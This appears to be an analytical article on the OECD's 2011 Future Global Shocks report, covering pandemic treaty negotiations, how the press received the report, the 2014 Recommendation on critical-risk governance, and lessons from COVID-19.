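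### Institutions and norms

The OECD wrote that efforts to govern sudden, high-impact events "face significant deficits". It called for stronger international and regional organisations, as well as stronger professional networks and public-private partnerships. Computer emergency teams, for example, can warn their counterparts abroad without going through foreign ministries. Partnerships bring in the companies that own the power lines and telephone networks.

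These institutions need norms, which in the report range from treaties and national laws to technical standards and codes of conduct. The report lists reliance on ineffective norms among the main deficiencies in risk governance. Banking rules before 2008, for example, let large banks use their own models to decide how much capital they needed. In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed stricter rules, including a limit on leverage. The committee has no legal power over its members, but they put the rules into their own law, which shows that a norm can change behaviour without being a treaty.

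### Rubin's compact for infectious diseases

Harvey Rubin's case study on pandemics contains the project's most concrete proposal, an International Compact for Infectious Diseases. Rubin found a dramatic lack of planning for producing and distributing countermeasures, which he blamed partly on poor information. Taylor (2011), in *Dramatic lack of planning harming pandemic preparation*, quotes him as saying that without effective surveillance it is difficult to predict which strain of a new disease is the greatest threat, and that this holds back the development of countermeasures.

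The compact has four missions, which Manufacturing Chemist lists in full. The table shows them next to the closest articles of the Pandemic Agreement that WHO's member states adopted in 2025.

| Rubin's compact | WHO Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|
| I. Information systems to monitor and report on infectious diseases, using epidemiological data, clinical trial information, agreements on transferring materials, and skills | Surveillance (Article 4); access to pathogens and sharing of benefits (12) |
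| II. A network of international centres for basic research on microbial threats | Research and development (9) |
| III. More capacity to produce and distribute vaccines and treatments for emerging and re-emerging infections | Local production (10); technology transfer (11); supply chains (13) |
| IV. International standards for best laboratory, regulatory and ethical practice | Strengthening of regulatory systems (8) |

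Rubin suggested paying for new drugs and vaccines through the Health Impact Fund, proposed in 2008. Participating countries would contribute a share of their GDP. Developers would sell their products at the lowest cost of production, and the fund would reward them according to how much the products improved health. This suits diseases that harm people every year, such as malaria or tuberculosis, better than it suits pandemics. A vaccine against a virus that has not yet spread improves nobody's health, so it would earn nothing until the pandemic came.

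Rubin wanted a voluntary compact because treaties take a long time to ratify and governments may see their enforcement clauses as a threat to sovereignty. The compact would rely on "linking compliance with benefits", so countries that shared data and followed the standards would gain from the research and the medicines.

### The Pandemic Agreement in 2026

WHO's members chose a treaty. Under their resolution of 20 May 2025 (WHO, 2025), countries can sign it only after they have adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. In the same resolution, members urged countries to follow the agreement voluntarily if a pandemic emergency comes first.

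Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, during a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and drugs they produce. The negotiators missed their first deadline, and Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that the May 2026 World Health Assembly gave them another year. In November member states reaffirmed their aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

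The dispute is about what countries get in return for their data. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its sequence. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal to keep samples and data with countries or regions. Manufacturers would have to accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO to use them.

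One argument against strict conditions is that manufacturers may get the sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that this is not the same as lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Both sides have a point. Companies began to design COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome appearing online, and having to sign a contract first could have delayed them. But a country that expects to be among the last to get the vaccine has little reason to share its samples quickly.

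Rubin was right that a treaty would be slow. The pandemic agreement is also weaker than the word "treaty" suggests. IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement* notes that it gives WHO no authority to direct national laws or to impose measures such as lockdowns and vaccination. The magazine Third World Resurgence objects that, apart from the annex, the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including those on technology transfer and fair access to medicines.

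A voluntary compact would have faced the same dispute over benefits, since Rubin's design depends on them. But an influenza framework that WHO's members adopted in May 2011, which needed no ratification, suggests that a softer agreement can settle the dispute sooner. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Under the framework, countries share their viruses, and manufacturers sign binding contracts that have secured WHO roughly a tenth of future pandemic influenza vaccine production. The framework covers only influenza, but members agreed on it in about four years, and it is in operation.

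### Who should act, and who should pay

The five recommendations in the press release are for policy makers in general and do not specify a ministry, budget or deadline. Preparing for even one kind of shock is expensive. *Financing for pandemic preparedness* (Duran Fernandez, 2024) cites a World Bank and WHO estimate that pandemic preparedness needs US$31.1 billion of investment a year. This is small compared with the cost of a severe pandemic, but finance ministers have to find the money every year for a benefit that may come decades later and partly in other countries.

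The lack of a ranking is easier to defend, because the OECD can't give orders to its members and their dangers differ. Canada has more to fear from solar storms than Portugal does, so one list of priorities for both would make little sense. A method for each country to rank the measures itself would have been more useful. It could, for example, have compared the cost of each measure with the number of different shocks it would help against. Trained emergency staff would rank high on that basis. Spare transformers would rank lower, although a country that needed them would have no quick substitute.

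## How the report was received and what the OECD did next

### The press in June and July 2011

Newspapers mostly repeated the OECD's press release. Central Banking's *OECD says crises will continue to occur* and the NZ Herald's *OECD's 5 threats to global economy* both reproduced the release's opening prediction almost word for word. The report's length may have encouraged this. The blog post *OECD Report*, based on only a skim of the 139 pages, called them fascinating and directed readers who wanted a shorter version to the press release.

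Emirates 24|7, a news site in Dubai, covered more of the report's argument than most outlets did. On 27 June it reported that globalisation made shocks more likely and more disruptive, with SARS and the Russian fires as examples. It also briefly mentioned the advice about early warning and international cooperation.

The NZ Herald's article came from the London newspaper *The Independent* and compared the five risks to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. The OECD had called more frequent shocks "likely", but the article said all five "will destabilise" the world economy more and more often, including solar storms, which do not become more common as the world becomes more connected. The article described the shocks as something that "will have to be endured" and left out almost all the OECD's advice on preparing for them. The Star presented the five as the only global shocks, though the OECD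 had picked them from a much longer list.

Press coverage left out most of the report's qualifications. According to Marien, the report gives a very low probability to another solar storm like that of 1859 and describes a single cyber attack as highly unlikely to become a global shock. Neither Emirates 24|7 nor the NZ Herald mentioned these points or the report's two-continent definition of a global shock. Central Banking covered only the financial part, but it did include the caveat that economists had several competing theories of what causes financial crises and how to prevent them.

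### Marien's verdict, and an argument about cyberwar

Marien called the report "distinctive and important" and thought that probably only the OECD could have issued it. This is fair, since few other organisations cover banking, public health and computer security. He also found parts of it hard to read, with technical charts on subjects such as the debts between banks and the spread of a pandemic through transport networks. He had little other criticism besides his objection about the omitted hazards, which he suggested a later volume might cover.

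Sommer and Brown's case study on cyber risks had drawn attention in January 2011. A Cato Institute post praised it as "refreshingly careful" and took it as evidence that talk of cyberwar was overblown and that there would be no computer equivalent of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The post quoted Sommer and Brown's complaint that people use the word "attack" for anything from a failed log-in to a sophisticated multistage assault, and that counting all of these together produces alarming but meaningless statistics. Sommer and Brown also objected to treating computer espionage as a step away from war, since it is another method of spying.

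In a post about Sommer and Brown's study, the Cato Institute went further than the study did, concluding that there was no crisis and that any cybersecurity failure was extremely unlikely to cause one. The institute left out Sommer and Brown's worry about networks failing during another disaster, though it admitted that its quotations were "cherry-picked".

### Who used which document

Outside authors wrote the case studies, so a citation of one of them is not evidence that anybody had used the main report.

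Jonas (2013) lists the main report as a reference in *Pandemic Risk*, a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2014*. She writes that the OECD considers a severe pandemic a top global catastrophic risk, above terrorism. Terrorism was not one of the report's five subjects, so the comparison may come from elsewhere.

The World Bank made the paper's main calculations itself. A severe influenza pandemic would cost about $3 trillion, so if there is a 1% chance of one each year, the expected loss is $30 billion a year. Bringing developing countries' animal and human health services up to international standards, which would repair the "weak links" in surveillance that worried the OECD, would cost up to $3.4 billion a year. Jonas put the benefit at $37 billion or more, mostly from avoided pandemics. But aid for pandemic prevention and preparedness fell from a peak of $1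 billion a year during the responses to bird flu and H1N1 to less than $450 million.

Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a conflict-prevention think tank, also drew on the main report in *Mitigating Economic Shock*. He argued that governments had invested heavily in preventing wars but had no comparable system for economic shocks, which might do people more harm. He cited the OECD's advice to coordinate internationally at every stage of managing a risk and to help societies organise themselves. But he cited eight other documents for the same case, and his proposal would probably have been much the same without the OECD report.

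GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, used only a case study by CENTRA Technology. When it looked into solar storms as a possible cause for donors, it cited the study on the poor state of risk assessment and on the $1.2 billion that Canada spent protecting Quebec's grid after the 1989 blackout. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has the same investigation on its website.

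The investigation is relevant to the main report's mention of damage estimates of "several trillion dollars" for a storm like that of 1859. According to a US Department of Homeland Security brief that GiveWell quotes, three prominent analyses had taken their estimates of the consequences from one consultant, John Kappenman, who had told Congress that a severe storm could cost several trillion dollars a year. The OECD's figure may well come from him too. Kappenman expected large transformers to fail around the world, but an American power industry body thought a voltage collapse was far more likely, with a blackout lasting hours and damage mainly to older transformers.

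GiveWell then commissioned further research from David Roodman, who examined Kappenman's scenario for a once-in-a-century storm, in which the magnetic field changes by 4,800 nanoteslas a minute in a band across the whole United States. Roodman found that this number seems to come from a misreading of its source and may be twice as high as it should be. It also came from a single Swedish town, further north than the band. GiveWell became more confident that Kappenman had overstated the risk, though it still thought the subject might deserve philanthropic money. The OECD's main report gives the figure in the trillions without mentioning this dispute.

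### From global shocks to critical risks

In 2011 the OECD also launched the High Level Risk Forum, where officials and company executives discuss how to prepare for large shocks. In a later letter to the British government, the OECD listed *Future Global Shocks* among the research it gave the Forum's members and linked to all five case studies. At the time, it was planning to produce a set of principles for national risk management by 2014.

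The Forum developed these into the Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks, which the OECD Council adopted on 6 May 2014, according to the OECD. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, though members are expected to do their best to follow them. All members have signed up to this one, as have Kazakhstan, Morocco and Tunisia. It has five principles:

1. Govern risk nationally in a way that covers all hazards and looks across borders.
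2. Prepare through foresight, risk assessments and plans for financing.
3. Raise awareness, so that households and companies invest in prevention.
4. Coordinate resources across government and beyond it, so that crisis management can adapt.
5. Make decisions about risk openly and accountably, and keep learning from experience and science.

Much of this resembles the 2011 advice, but the threshold is different. A critical risk is one whose consequences would be nationally significant, even if they do not reach a second continent. The OECD's list of such events between 2016 and 2023 includes the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, and a rockslide in Switzerland that killed eight. Governments can act more easily on national risks because they have the laws and budgets to do so. The drawback is that the spread of damage between continents, the main subject of the 2011 report,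 became one consideration among many.

The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* is the clearest evidence that the report influenced this work. It uses surveys that ran until 2025, so it appeared that year or later. Its opening chapter cites the main 2011 report when explaining why global shocks had increased. It lists the causes as technological interdependence, global mobility, social networking, concentrations of population and fast technological change. Marien's list of the 2011 drivers has herd behaviour and concentration in hubs instead of social networking and technological change, so the OECD seems to have updated the argument while keeping the citation.

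This shows that the OECD still used the report's diagnosis more than a decade later, but not that any of the five principles came from the report. The same chapter says that leading ideas and practices of the time inspired the main provisions, and it lists crises that preceded the Recommendation, including the Japanese earthquake, the volcanic ash cloud and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. After these crises, the OECD might well have written something similar without the report. The Recommendation was also more cautious than the report about connections. According to a summary of the OECD's *Recommendation of the council on the governance of critical risks* (2014), connections only "seem to amplify" the economic damage from disasters.

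Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the 2011 report's sponsor Oliver Wyman, also became a strategic partner of the Forum and took part in the first review of the Recommendation, the OECD's *Assessing global progress in the governance of critical risks* (2018). The review used a 2016 survey of 34 countries. Many had adopted national strategies and put somebody in charge of them, but progress was uneven, especially in protecting infrastructure and learning from past crises. The OECD nevertheless concluded that, with a few exceptions, countries could stop disasters from disrupting society for long or spreading to the whole economy, but two years later the COVID-19 pandemic caused prolonged social disruption and economy-wide damage.

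### COVID-19 as a test

Of the events since 2011, COVID-19 best fits the report's definition of a global shock. By early 2023, OECD countries had officially recorded more than 3.26 million deaths from it, which is probably an undercount. In the first half of 2020, world industrial production and goods trade fell about as far as they had in the financial crisis.

The report relayed experts' view that the next pandemic virus would most likely be a new form of influenza A, but a coronavirus caused COVID-19. One miss doesn't make this a bad forecast, because influenza had caused four pandemics since 1918 and "most likely" leaves room for other viruses. The report also used SARS, another coronavirus disease, as its example of a fast-spreading disease. But governments that planned mainly for influenza were less prepared for COVID-19, because antiviral drugs against influenza do nothing against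 a coronavirus, whereas masks and laboratories are useful against both. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The report's warnings about surveillance and countermeasures held up better. The OECD's *First lessons from government evaluations of COVID‑19 responses* reviews 67 evaluations from 18 member countries, covering the first 15 months of the pandemic, and finds that preparedness was "generally insufficient". Some governments could not get current figures on how many intensive care beds were free. French planners had concentrated on terrorism and held few pandemic drills. These failures occurred in rich countries, whereas the OECD's concern in 2011 had been about surveillance in developing countries.

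Public bodies in the countries concerned produced these evaluations and were likely to be lenient, so their unfavourable verdict is fairly credible. There is less evidence on hospitals and other critical sectors, because only 11 of the 67 evaluations examined how well prepared they were. In a survey the OECD published in 2018, only 7 of 34 countries counted health care as critical infrastructure. The OECD says it saw the need to strengthen such infrastructure against pandemics as early as 2011, but it cites Rubin's case study for this, so the statement is not evidence of the main report's influence.

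Most national risk assessments included a pandemic. Yet Colombo, head of the OECD's Health Division, wrote in *Enhancing co-operation to create better health policies for safer and healthier lives* that the virus took even most advanced health systems by surprise. Both can be true because a ministry can list a pandemic among its top risks without preparing for one, for example by buying masks. In its later review, the OECD found a "clear gap" between analysing risks and using the results to decide what to invest in. The 2011 report gave a whole chapter to maps and models, but better ones would not have closed this gap by themselves.

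Countermeasures were scarce at first, as the report had warned. Lee and Min, in a chapter for the OECD on the pandemic response, note that governments can only contain and slow a disease until effective drugs or vaccines exist. But the first vaccines were in use within a year, far sooner than usual. The OECD credits public funding, emergency authorisation and investment in distribution for this speed, so governments partly made up during the crisis for what they hadn't prepared beforehand.

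Some of the most useful preparation for the COVID-19 pandemic had been made for other reasons. Households had broadband, and 22 of 34 OECD governments reported that they already had the technology for their staff to work from home. The 2011 report had treated computer networks largely as a source of shocks, but in 2020 they allowed offices, schools and doctors to keep working. This counts in favour of the report's advice on societal resilience, although the networks had not been built for that purpose.

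It is much harder to tell whether following the OECD's advice saved lives. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022 and found that standard ratings of pandemic preparedness did not explain differences in infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The ratings don't measure compliance with the Recommendation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a country with good plans on paper will do well.

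### After the pandemic

The Forum next worked on new and poorly understood dangers. According to the OECD's *Risk governance* page, it held a workshop with the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which was studying existential risks. The OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* (2024) then set out seven steps for governments: identifying such risks, assessing them and sharing the information, looking for gaps in their own capacity, deciding on recommendations, testing them in exercises, writing flexible plans, and putting the recommendations into policy and budgets.

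The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* applied these steps to four countries. Israel did best, because one agency there combines the threat assessments of many others into a document that binds all ministries. Ireland was good at identifying risks but held no regular exercises for emerging ones, and the US Department of Homeland Security had no single office in charge of assessing all emerging risks. The study also used artificial intelligence (AI) as an example of the first step. An OECD expert group reviewed about 250 sources and listed 36 potential risks and 17 potential benefits of AI.

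*Tracking Progress* also names AI among the technological risks that governments need to understand better. Its account of the Recommendation's effects is mostly favourable. More countries now have national risk assessments, and the OECD reports that Germany cites the Recommendation in its resilience strategy and Ireland cites OECD guidance in its rules for critical infrastructure. The Recommendation's effects are better documented than any influence of the 2011 report itself.

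Progress has been weakest in the areas most specific to global shocks. International cooperation is still among the least developed and least practised elements of crisis management. Compared with 2016, fewer countries support research on specific emerging risks or model the links between different kinds of risk, although the OECD had asked for more of both. Fewer also review their policies after a disaster, even though disasters have become more common. The OECD describes the declines as slight, and they could partly reflect differences in which countries answered the two surveys.
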